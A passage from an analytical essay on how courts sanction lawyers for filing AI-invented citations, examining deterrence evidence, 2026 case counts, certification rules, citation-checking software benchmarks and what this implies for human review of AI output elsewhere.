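Other judges had treated similar conduct more mildly. Five days before Manasco's order, a bankruptcy court in *In re Martin* fined a lawyer $5,500 for filing invented authorities and ordered him and a senior partner to attend AI training. In *Lacey*, Wilner made the two firms pay but imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told *MIT Technology Review* that there had been "an overreaction by a lot of judges", and compared missing an AI error to missing an error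 by a first-year lawyer.

Artigliere and Hamilton proposed that judges rate each case as low, medium or high on the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, the response once the error was discovered, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to measures such as a corrected filing, training or payment of the other side's costs, while removal from the case and referral to the bar would require high ratings. They thought this approach might have led to lighter sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* that differed among the three lawyers.

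Treating the lawyers differently seems fair, since only one of them knew where the citations came from. Giving so much weight to harm is harder to justify. A false citation often does little damage because the opponent catches it in time, so a lighter penalty would reward a careless lawyer for the opponent's checking.

Judges in many of the cases Belanger reviewed noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, which limits the damage, but it also gives them less reason to check AI output if they expect a prompt apology to result in only a small fine.

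Neither side had good evidence about deterrence. Artigliere and Hamilton thought harsh sanctions meant to send a message were probably ineffective, but offered no data. Manasco's inference from the number of cases fails because lawyers were increasingly using AI, and there might have been many more cases without the fines. Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards and feedback suggests that incentives may help without solving the problem.

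### The fall in 2026

In February 2026 Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The number of rulings in the Charlotin database has since fallen. This table shows the counts reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, ABA Journal, November 23, 2026), with daily averages added for comparison.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
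| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October 1 to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

The count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. It then appears to halve, but that drop is less reliable because Charlotin learns of many rulings late. His total of 2,334 cases includes 1,390 from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. An older copy of his list, apparently from late January 2026, had 912 cases, of which at most 862 were from before 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling, he has since added at least 82 cases from before 2026.

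The older copy also listed 50 cases from January 9 to 23, or 3.3 a day, compared with an eventual average of 5.1 a day for the quarter. If the latest figures are equally incomplete, the true rate in October and November was about 3.3 a day, down about a fifth from the third quarter instead of nearly half.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues' tests showed that progress on citations had not been steady up to late 2025.

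Penalties may also have contributed, but the counts cannot show how much, partly because a ruling can come long after the filing. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case, the lawyer filed the false citations in January 2026 and the court fined him in November. That same month, Law360 reported, a Delaware federal magistrate judge fined two other lawyers for a brief from the previous year. Many of the rulings from early 2026 must therefore concern filings made in 2025, some of them perhaps before *Johnson v. Dunn*. A graph of rulings by quarter would blur any change in behaviour that followed that order.

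The counts also aren't adjusted for growth in AI use. If the number of AI-assisted filings had risen by half between the first and third quarters, a 19% fall in cases would mean a 46% fall in cases per AI-assisted filing. In that case, lawyers might have become much more careful than the raw count suggests, or the tools might have become much more accurate.

Changes in how researchers find cases can also affect the count. Westlaw and Lexis put notices above decisions that discuss invented citations. According to the UNC Law Library, a law librarian who tracked these decisions with a Westlaw alert did not learn that the notice's wording had changed until the alert stopped working. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so a similar change could reduce his count without any change in court filings. Judges may also have stopped writing about minor incidents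 now that such incidents are familiar.

Finally, lawyers may have learned to avoid the errors that are easiest to catch. A lawyer who fears a fine could start looking up every case without reading any. Invented cases would then disappear from that lawyer's briefs, but misdescribed cases, which opponents are more likely to miss, would remain. Penalties would have lowered the count by changing behaviour, but the lawyer would still not be doing what the courts require.

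### Separating lawyers from everyone else

More than half of the cases in the Charlotin database involve people who represent themselves in court. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 160 US cases involving self-represented people, compared with 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. Self-represented people made up 28 of the 50 entries from January 2026. If their share was the same for the whole first quarter, a one-third drop in their cases would explain the entire fall by the third quarter, with no change among lawyers.

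The available figures for US lawyers alone end too early to show whether the decline extends to them. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases cover about 28 months, up to October 2025. By February 18, 2026, Elrod counted 239 in the same database. The two counts use slightly different criteria, but the total roughly doubled in little more than four months. *Johnson v. Dunn* evidently did not stop the growth in rulings immediately, although many of those rulings probably concerned filings made before the lawyers could have read the decision.

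Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help test whether penalties deter lawyers. Both groups use the same improving chatbots, but only lawyers risk their licence and their reputation with clients. If penalties work, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than the rest. Users can filter the database by type of party, so this would be easy to try. The test would be imperfect, because courts also penalise people who represent themselves, and lawyers are more likely to pay for better tools.

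The count also has to be compared with the number of cases filed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article from a company that sells software to lawyers, compared more than 955 documented US incidents with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, or about one incident for every 41,000 cases. Charlotin also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

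But most of those 40 million cases are the wrong comparison, because many never produce a brief that cites other decisions, and many of the briefs that do cite decisions were written without AI. Judging whether penalties deter lawyers requires knowing the share of AI-assisted briefs that they file unchecked, which nobody has measured.

A narrower count, limited to federal courts, would be easier to interpret. The UIC Law Library reported more than 220 cases on federal dockets in the first quarter of 2026. Federal courts keep central records of filings, so a researcher could track that figure over time and divide it by the number of briefs lawyers filed.

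### Failures after a warning

Lawyers who offend again after a warning are a better test, because they can't plead ignorance. One is W. Perry Hall, whose apology in the Alabama Supreme Court contained new fake citations. Hall represented two grandchildren in a family dispute over trusts. His opening brief contained several nonexistent cases and many false quotations, which his opponent pointed out in a brief. In a single footnote, Hall admitted only to misquoting two law journal articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool and wrote that "the mistake will not recur".

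The second and third cases cited after that promise do not exist. His opponent had already told the court that one of them, "Ex parte United Services Automobile Association", could not be found, but Hall cited it four times in his reply brief. In April 2026 the court dismissed the appeal, ordered Hall to pay $17,200 for the other side's fees and costs, required another lawyer to co-sign anything he files there, and referred him to the state bar.

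Hall's conduct is hard to explain as ignorance, but it doesn't look like a calculated risk either. His opponent had just shown that they were checking his citations, so a lawyer weighing the odds would have expected them to check again. Justice Greg Cook could hardly imagine how it had happened "absent, perhaps, using AI to craft the apology". If Hall did let an AI tool write the reply and barely read it, he may never have considered the risk. McCool did not need to decide whether Hall had acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, because the waste of time was the same in each case.

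The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, Richard Rollo, had even more reason to know better. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, when he used it to help draft the brief, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He also taught colleagues to use such tools, and more than 200 of the firm's staff had completed AI training by January 2026, according to a Ukrainian news article about the ruling, *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (InternetUA, 2026). He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

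Rollo's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. When his opponents objected, he told the Delaware Court of Chancery that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", and accused his opponents of seeking a "litigation advantage". The corrected brief still cited one of those authorities, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a claim about managers' financial interests. That claim does not appear in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

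Rollo corrected only the part of the error that was easiest to prove, despite the obvious risk of getting caught again. He may have been defending a position he knew was weak, or he may still not have read the cases. His $2,500 fine was for what Bureau of AI summarises as a lack of care, a much milder description than Manasco's.

These lawyers had received a warning but not yet a penalty for the conduct in question, so their cases test whether knowledge alone is enough to make lawyers check. Repeat offences after a sanction would be better evidence about penalties, but they are harder to identify. In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers, all solo practitioners or at small firms, appeared in more than one case and accounted for 12 of the 114 cases. Four appeared twice, and courts criticized the fifth, Panichi, in four cases within 30 days.

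Many of these may not be failures of deterrence. Appeals take months, so Panichi could have filed all four sets of papers before any court sanctioned him. To count true repeat offences, a researcher would need the dates of each filing and of the first sanction. A low count would not prove that sanctions work, since most lawyers in the sample had not had long to reoffend, and a lawyer who files another false citation may not get caught.

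A few lawyers clearly kept filing unchecked AI output after a court had intervened. Judge Failla said one of them, Feldman, had failed to "learn from his mistakes" (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026). The New York State Bar Association describes a New York case in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the filer knew of the problem. An Ohio federal judge who fined two lawyers for repeated AI errors called their conduct the most egregious Rule 11 violation he had seen in 46 years on the bench (Perez, *'Almost At A Loss For Words'*, 2026).

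Such cases show that neither warnings nor penalties stop everyone, but they cannot show how many lawyers were deterred, because court records don't include the times a lawyer reads about *Johnson v. Dunn* and then opens every cited case.

### Comparing strict and lenient courts

Lawyers in northern Alabama continued to file false citations after *Johnson v. Dunn*. In March 2026, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned Edward May for fabricating quotations in a filing no more than a few weeks old (*State National Insurance Company, Inc. v. Damon Treadwell, et al*, 2026). Two months later, a federal judge in Birmingham barred a lawyer from the district for misusing AI and destroying the evidence, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026). The harsher sanctions may still have deterred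 some lawyers, since nobody knows how many would have done the same without them.

Courts differ enough in severity to allow a comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that a judge ordered a former lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees to send the sanctions opinion to all her clients, opposing lawyers and judges in active cases, an order similar to Manasco's. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a Maine federal judge required only a training course and new office procedures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his errors quickly. The UIC Law Library describes a panel of judges who only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over a colleague's dissent.

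Comparing the number of sanctions in strict and lenient courts would not settle whether penalties have changed lawyers' behavior, because strict judges may look harder for false citations and write about them more often. Researchers should instead take random samples of filed briefs, whether or not anyone complained about them, and check the citations. Software such as Liu and colleagues' checker could do much of the checking. Counting errors by the date of the brief would also keep the delay between filing and ruling from affecting the results.

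The researchers would then compare the change in northern Alabama after July 2025 with the change over the same period in similar districts where judges remained lenient. Better models and wider use of AI should affect both groups, so a larger fall in northern Alabama would suggest that the sanctions had worked. But lawyers elsewhere also read about *Johnson v. Dunn*, so the comparison would miss any effect the case had on the whole profession.

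A comparison within one court might be more convincing. Most federal district courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so the lawyers who appear before a strict judge should be much like those who appear before a lenient one. If lawyers make fewer errors before the strict judge, the judge is probably the reason. But if some lawyers check everything because any case might go to the strict judge, the comparison would again understate the effect.

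If 1% of lawyers' briefs before lenient judges cited an invented case, a study would need roughly 4,700 briefs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate half as high before strict judges. Experienced lawyers would also have to read a random sample of the cited decisions, because checking only for invented cases would make lawyers who confirm that a case exists but never read it appear fully compliant.

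## Which causes sanctions can reach and which they cannot

A comparison of strict and lenient courts could show whether penalties reduce false citations overall, but not which lawyers changed their habits. A lawyer's response to higher penalties should depend on which of the six explanations for skipping verification applies. One who has decided that checking isn't worth the effort should check more when penalties rise, while one who believes that a chatbot retrieves real cases has no reason to.

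The explanations also imply different effects for training and better tools. The table shows how changing one factor alone would affect how often lawyers check AI output under each explanation.

| Explanation | Penalties rise | Training spreads | Tools make fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about the tool | No direct effect | Much more checking, if the training covers the task at hand | No change, since these lawyers did not check before |
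| Trust in a legal product | Little effect | More checking, if the training covers that product | Less checking |
| Delegation | Signers check more or refuse to sign | Little effect, unless it settles who checks | Little effect |
| Time and money | More existence checks, few more support checks | Little effect | Less checking, since a check costs the same and finds less |
| Automation bias | Little effect | Little effect | Less checking |
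| Choice | More checking | Little effect, since these lawyers know the risk | Less checking |

Better tools should reduce false citations in filings whichever explanation is right, so the fall in reported cases during 2026 is compatible with all six. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin credits awareness of hallucinations as well as better models. But awareness could mean that lawyers who didn't know the risk have learned of it, or that those who already knew have become more afraid of getting caught.

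### When a calculating lawyer would check

A simple model shows how penalties affect a lawyer who weighs costs against benefits. A check costs c in the lawyer's time. It prevents a loss only if the draft contains a false authority, the check would find it, and someone in court would otherwise notice it. If p, r and q are the lawyer's estimates of those three chances, and S is the loss that would follow, the lawyer checks when

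p × r × q × S > c.

Suppose r is 0.9, q is 0.5 and c is $300, a little over half an hour at $500 an hour. These numbers and the losses in the table are invented. The two middle columns show how much a check saves on average, which has to exceed $300 for the check to be worthwhile.

| Lawyer's estimate of p | Average saving if the loss is $10,000 | Average saving if the loss is $100,000 | Loss above which checking pays |
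|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | None is large enough |
| 0.1% | $4.50 | $45 | $666,667 |
| 1% | $45 | $450 | $66,667 |
| 10% | $450 | $4,500 | $6,667 |

Raising the penalty from $10,000 to $100,000 will make a lawyer who puts p at 1% start checking, but not one who puts p at 0.1%. A lawyer who thinks p is zero won't check, whatever the penalty.

Correcting a lawyer's estimate of p can therefore do as much as a very large penalty. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, about 87% of briefs with 30 citations would contain a false one. A lawyer who knew that would check to avoid a loss of only about $770 if the chance of detection were 50%, or about $3,800 if it were 10%. Lawyers who use such a chatbot, weigh the risk and still don't check probably greatly underestimate p. News of sanctions can raise their estimates of both p and S, and the effect on p may matter more.

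The loss can also be much larger than the fine, but this deters only lawyers who hear about it. T. Michael Morgan paid $1,000 for his part in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused him permission to appear in a case there, partly because of that sanction.

In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the loss, without requiring courts to be harsher. But lawyers have little basis for estimating that chance because, as the UNC Law Library points out, only errors that are caught and reported become public.

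The model also provides a possible reason why penalties might lead lawyers to check that cited cases exist but not that they support the draft's claims. Reading 30 decisions costs $3,750 at the same hourly rate. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is an even chance that the draft misdescribes a case, a 90% chance that reading would reveal the error, and a 10% chance that anyone in court would otherwise notice it. Reading the cases is then worth the cost only if the loss from being caught exceeds about $83,000.

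The model fails for people who aren't calculating. A lawyer who never thinks of checking doesn't estimate p, so a larger penalty has no effect. W. Perry Hall, who cited new fake cases just after getting caught, may be an example.

It also treats p as independent of the lawyer's wishes. A tired lawyer who wants to finish has a motive to believe the draft is fine, so a low estimate of p may be the result of not wanting to check rather than the reason for it. The burden of checking also varies. Half an hour is much harder to spare at 11 p.m. on the due date than a week earlier, and a threat of punishment doesn't give the lawyer more time.

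The model describes one person. In a team, each lawyer may estimate p as close to zero because they assume a colleague has already checked. A higher penalty corrects that assumption only if it prompts them to ask whether anyone has.

### How far penalties reach each cause

Lawyers who choose to skip the check are, in principle, the easiest to deter. A moderate penalty and a fair chance of detection should be enough to stop them from citing invented cases, because checking that a case exists takes little effort. Harsh sanctions for a few lawyers may deter less than a reliable $2,000 fine if the rest think they won't get caught. No study has shown that such lawyers respond this way, so this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

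Penalties can also reach delegation if they fall on someone who can change the routine. Signing lawyers know whether they have opened the cited cases, whatever they believe about AI or their colleagues, so a fine for signing unread work makes it clear that they must read it or refuse to sign. Fines on firms may work better, since a firm can decide who checks and when. Timing matters because drafts change. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, the lawyer added AI quotations after the paralegal's check. Ken Crutchfield, a writer whom Calvert quotes, recommends a complete review after drafting and editing, which would have covered those additions.

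Penalties are only partly effective when lawyers skip verification for lack of time or money. They can persuade a busy lawyer to spend half an hour looking up cases, but probably not a full day reading them for a fixed fee. Some lawyers will turn down work instead, like the Oregon lawyer who said he would never again act as local counsel for someone from out of state. If lawyers turn down poorly paid cases for the same reason, some of the harm will fall on clients who can't afford other lawyers.

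Penalties alone do little to correct mistaken beliefs, although publicity about them has taught many lawyers that chatbots invent cases. The remaining misunderstandings are narrower and involve chatbots that add quotations while editing, summaries of a lawyer's own documents, and AI text above search results. The Boston University experiment suggests that a warning works best when it is about the task at hand, so a short explanation of how a particular error happened may teach other lawyers more than the size of the fine.

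The same applies to trust in legal products. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit named CoCounsel and described its errors, which gave other users a specific reason to check. But lawyers still lack the figures needed to estimate p for each product. Williams found that New York's courts and bar associations repeatedly ask for error rates and lists of unsuitable uses that do not exist, then rely on training and checklists instead. But in a survey he cites, nearly half of law firm respondents reported having no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI.

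Sanctions are less likely to affect automation bias than any other cause. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who had rewards and immediate feedback still followed more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers, and a sanction that may arrive months later is a weaker incentive. Fear might make a lawyer more vigilant for a while, but that vigilance would fade after weeks of accurate citations. A procedure that requires somebody to open each case is more promising than asking lawyers to stay alert.

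### Certification rules

Many courts have responded with rules that make filers vouch for their citations. The best-known early proposal was the Fifth Circuit's certificate about AI use and human checking. Elrod explained that the court dropped it because it thought its existing rules were enough. Several law scholars who spoke to Law360 for *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* agreed with the decision and hoped other courts would follow it.

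The rule probably would not have stopped Heather Hersh, whose brief led to Elrod's opinion. She had recently sworn that her firm was reinforcing diligence and candour, and she did not mention AI in her first answer to the court. A lawyer like that might well sign a false certificate. The certificate would still have helped the court afterwards, because a judge can penalise a false statement about what someone did without first deciding how much inquiry was reasonable.

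The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, took the opposite course on November 20, 2026. Its new rule requires filers to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson reports that from the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by refusing to consider the affected argument, striking the document, or deciding or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines and legal fees. These powers increase the penalty for a false citation. They also make a penalty more likely, because judges can disregard an argument instead of holding a separate hearing about the lawyer. But the client then loses the argument, even if they had no way of knowing that the lawyer had not checked.

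State courts have mostly tied the duty to verify AI output to the signature that every filing already carries. Their rules differ in what the signer promises and in how far each has progressed toward adoption.

New York has the most cautious version. The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules. Part 161 states that filers should not have to disclose AI use, but it lets each judge adopt a model rule. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must review the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated or fictitious material. The rule also states that AI tools can generate fictitious citations, which warns lawyers who believe otherwise. It is weak against misdescribed cases, because a lawyer can argue that a real case cited for the wrong point is not "fictitious". It also applies only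 to people who know they are using AI, and someone who copies a summary from a search page may not know.

Florida's rule avoids that problem by applying to every filing. The Supreme Court of Florida amended its rule on signatures in *In re* (2026), effective June 15, 2026. Each signer now represents that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". For other claims, such as having good grounds for the document, the signer vouches only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The representation about authorities has no such qualification, so a partner who signs a trusted colleague's brief makes a false representation if one of its cases does not exist. The rule is therefore well suited to cases where the signer delegated the work. A court may then impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal, but does not have to impose a sanction.

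The Supreme Court of Texas has proposed something similar. Its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers represent that they verified the filing, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The version for appeals adds citations to the trial record, so it would have covered a brief like the one by New Mexico lawyer Stephen Aarons, which described witnesses who did not exist.

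The Texas proposal also limits judges. They must presume good faith and keep the sanction proportionate. Before striking a filing, they must try milder sanctions or explain why those would not be enough. An official comment says the rule does not govern disputes about how to interpret a case. The exclusion is sensible because lawyers often disagree about what a decision means, but it gives a lawyer who has misdescribed a case an obvious defence. Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer who kept false statements of law in his corrected brief, insisted that his authorities supported his arguments.

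The Supreme Court of Texas expected the change to take effect on October 1, 2026. In early September, its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and in October *Commit or Abstain?* described the change as proposed.

According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and the State Bar has proposed amending its candour rule to make lawyers verify their authorities. Some trial courts already have their own rules. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules*, for example, require anyone who uses generative AI for a submission to review it for hallucinated output.

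| Court or body | Status | What the filer must do or state |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Not adopted | State that they used no generative AI, or that a human checked the AI text |
| Tenth Circuit | Applies from 2027 | Certify that a human verified all authorities and quotations |
| New York model rule | Optional for judges since June 1, 2026 | Review AI-assisted papers; signing certifies that they contain nothing fabricated |
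| Florida | In force since June 15, 2026 | Represent that the authorities exist and that the filing cites them accurately |
| Texas | Preliminary approval, June 26, 2026 | Represent that they verified the filing and that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| State Bar of California | Proposed | Verify that authorities exist and are accurate |

Making the promise part of the signature makes lawyers easier to punish but does little to remind them to check. A lawyer in Florida signs as before and sees nothing new on the page. For someone with automation bias, a required separate statement, written out for each filing, would probably work better, at least until staff start copying it from the last brief. Lawyers can likewise click through Morgan & Morgan's warning out of habit.

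The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) suits delegated work better because it requires a certificate with every filing in Judge Wang's cases, signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the partner who put AI research into an outline without telling the other firm would have had to sign, and his colleagues would probably have learned which parts to check before they filed. But the certificate may state that the filer "or another human" reviewed the AI text, so two people can each sign it honestly believing the other did the review. The lawyer and paralegal in *Del Biaggio* each believed this about the other.

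Other rules require lawyers to disclose AI use. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page, and the judge can demand to know which parts were prepared with it, according to Yeary (2026). Disclosure raises the chance of detection because opponents and judges can see which briefs to check. It becomes less useful as AI use becomes normal, and if nearly every brief carries the notice, it no longer helps them choose. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work.

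Florida's Supreme Court has forbidden its lower courts to require disclosure or certification of AI use because it wanted to end what it called a "patchwork" of local obligations. A uniform rule helps lawyers who work across the state, but it also prevents Florida judges from trying a certificate like the one in Colorado. Judges in the Western District of North Carolina, by contrast, require filers to certify that they did not use AI. Such a ban can reach only filers who recognise when they are using AI and are willing to say so.

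Federal magistrate judge Fuentes withdrew an AI order as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. In June 2026, however, Connecticut's judges began requiring filers to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, and threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. No published study compares false citations before and after any of these rules.

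### Copies of the cited cases

Courts that suspect an invented case often order the lawyer to supply a copy, as Castel did in *Mata*. This is a good test, because a lawyer can't obtain a genuine copy of a decision that doesn't exist.

The same requirement could prevent errors if it applied to every brief before filing. A missing copy would be visible at once, so the chance of detecting an invented case in the model would be close to 1. The requirement would work well against automation bias, because someone would have to retrieve each case whether or not they believed that the AI could be wrong. It would also work well against delegation, because a signing lawyer can see in a minute whether a draft comes with all its cases, even without knowing who wrote it or how.

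However, a paralegal can download 30 decisions without opening any, and the brief may still misdescribe half of them. Marking the relevant passage in each copy, as the Texas lawyer began requiring after his clerk's error, comes closer to checking that the decisions support the brief. It also makes the rule take longer to follow, which matters most to the lawyers who were already short of time.

Copies can also be fake, as they were in *Mata*. According to the UNC Law Library, when Castel attached the text of the invented "Varghese" decision to his ruling as a warning, both Westlaw and Lexis imported it in full, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They corrected this within days. A link to the decision in a court's own records or an established database is still harder to forge than an attached document, and it would spare the court thousands of pages.

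### Software that checks citations

The simplest citation-checking software tests only whether a case exists. Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the CourtListener database, offers a free page that looks up one citation at a time, and a service that lets developers check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks, writing for the organisation, says that the lookup does not test whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and that checking this "still takes a careful read".

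Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure whether AI could do more of this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 statements of what a case had decided, written by language models for an earlier study, and checked each statement by hand. The full set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false.

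The researchers planted five types of error: citations that lead to no case, citations that pair one case's name with another's volume and page, citations to the wrong page of the right case, quotations with one or two words replaced by synonyms, and excerpts altered to change what a case decided.

The researchers tested five models on 390 of the items, alone and as agents. An agent could take up to 30 steps per item, such as searching CourtListener or the web, opening a decision, or looking for a phrase in it. After each step, it updated a list that marked every citation as correct, false or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and similar search tools.

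They scored each system on recall (the share of planted errors it found) and precision (the share of its alarms that were right). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B as an agent | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
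| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

GPT-5's recall rose by 26 points when it could search. As an agent, it caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, a somewhat smaller share of the misdescribed cases, and only about half of the wrong page numbers. Claude Code raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

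These percentages mean very different amounts of work for a lawyer. If the test items had the same mix of true and false citations as the full set, GPT-5's agent raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 genuine citations, and Claude Code about six. In a brief with 30 genuine citations, that would be about 12 false alarms with GPT-5's agent and about two with Claude Code. At 15 minutes per case, checking them would take three hours or half an hour, compared with 7.5 hours to read all 30. Either system would save time, but a lawyer who read only the flagged cases would not catch false citations that the software had failed to flag.

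Many false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test items included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 marked 25.0% as false because it more often searched other sources before answering. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why errors in page references were the hardest to detect.

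The benchmark is easier than real briefs in some ways and harder in others. Its nonexistent citations have implausible volume or page numbers, which are probably easier to spot than the plausible ones that chatbots invent. But a quotation with one word replaced by a synonym is harder to catch than a wholly fabricated one. The items were also short. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps on average for items with three or four citations, so a 30-citation brief might take more than 100, and running out of steps caused over a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed. The tested models are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may do better. The checker also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

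Cheaper models might take over part of the support check. *Commit or Abstain?* tested "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The best of them matched the most accurate of the six ordinary models at choosing the right holding, at about one fifty-fifth of the cost. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items where none was right and rejected the correct holding in 26.2% of the items that had one. The test gave the models only the passage that cited the case, not the cited decision, so it tested legal plausibility. A real support check would also have to retrieve the decision and compare it with the brief.

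Software helps most with lack of time, because it can almost instantly check that a case exists. It helps with automation bias only if it runs automatically, because a lawyer who doesn't think to look up a case won't think to run a program that does it. A firm could build the check into its filing procedure, and a court could run it on every brief it receives. Routine checks by courts would raise the chance of detection for everyone, including lawyers who skip verification by choice.

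The main weakness is that people may trust the checker as they trusted the drafting tool. State Farm's lawyer Jacquelene Robinson said she filed invented cases because she thought Irys had run its own citation check. A tool that reports "no problems found" after confirming only that the cases exist could discourage a lawyer from reading them. The checker should state which checks it ran on each citation and which it could not complete.

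Software and people can check citations only against the case law they can access. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts only increase sanctions, people without a lawyer may give up on AI because they have no reliable way to verify its citations. Lawyers without a database subscription face a milder form of the same problem. In Canada, where the free public database CanLII covers courts across the country, one tribunal said that verifying a case takes only "a simple search". The United States has no free equivalent with complete coverage, so when a free tool fails to find a case, a lawyer without Westlaw or Lexis may struggle to tell whether the case is fake or just missing from the tool.

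## What this shows about human review of AI outside law

A case citation is one of the easiest AI outputs for a person to check, even with incomplete databases. Hospitals, government agencies and companies also rely on people to catch AI errors, often where the errors are much harder to find.

### Why court citations are an easy case

Several features of court filings should encourage checking. A named lawyer signs the document and is responsible for it. With the right database, anyone can look up a case in seconds. The other side usually has a lawyer who gains from finding errors, and the penalties are personal and public. If some lawyers cite invented cases even under these conditions, human review of AI output will probably do worse where they are missing.

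| AI output | Who answers for it | How a reviewer can find the truth | Who else might find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in a court filing | The lawyer who signs | Look up the case | The opposing lawyer and the judge |
| Reference in a research paper | The named authors | Look up the paper | Editors, peer reviewers and readers |
| Suggested diagnosis | The treating doctor | Examine the patient, run tests or wait | Sometimes a colleague |
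| Prediction that a defendant will reoffend | The judge who relies on it | Nothing to look up when the judge decides | The defendant, who often cannot inspect the tool |

Research papers are the closest comparison to court filings. Authors sign them and the references are easy to look up, but nobody is paid to challenge them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

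These figures fit the idea that a paid opponent makes a difference, but they don't establish it. Court rulings on false citations also rose steeply until early 2026, and the biomedical figures end then, so they cannot show whether papers have since improved too. Even at the latest rate, the researchers detected no fabricated references in more than 99% of the papers.

Public proceedings and sanctions encourage lawyers to check AI output, and Scientific American notes that they also make court errors comparatively easy to track. It adds that uncaught AI errors have embarrassed journalists, software developers, academics and government consultants. *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on public discussion, contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations, as its author has acknowledged. Lawyers may look more careless than other professionals partly because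 more people check their work. A hospital or agency that knows of no failures therefore has little evidence that its reviewers are catching errors.

Some fields also have safeguards that courts lack. A programmer can run AI-written code and find some of its errors immediately, without any threat of punishment.

### Two rates and a blind spot

Williams argues that lawyers' duties in effect require appropriate reliance, which depends on how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

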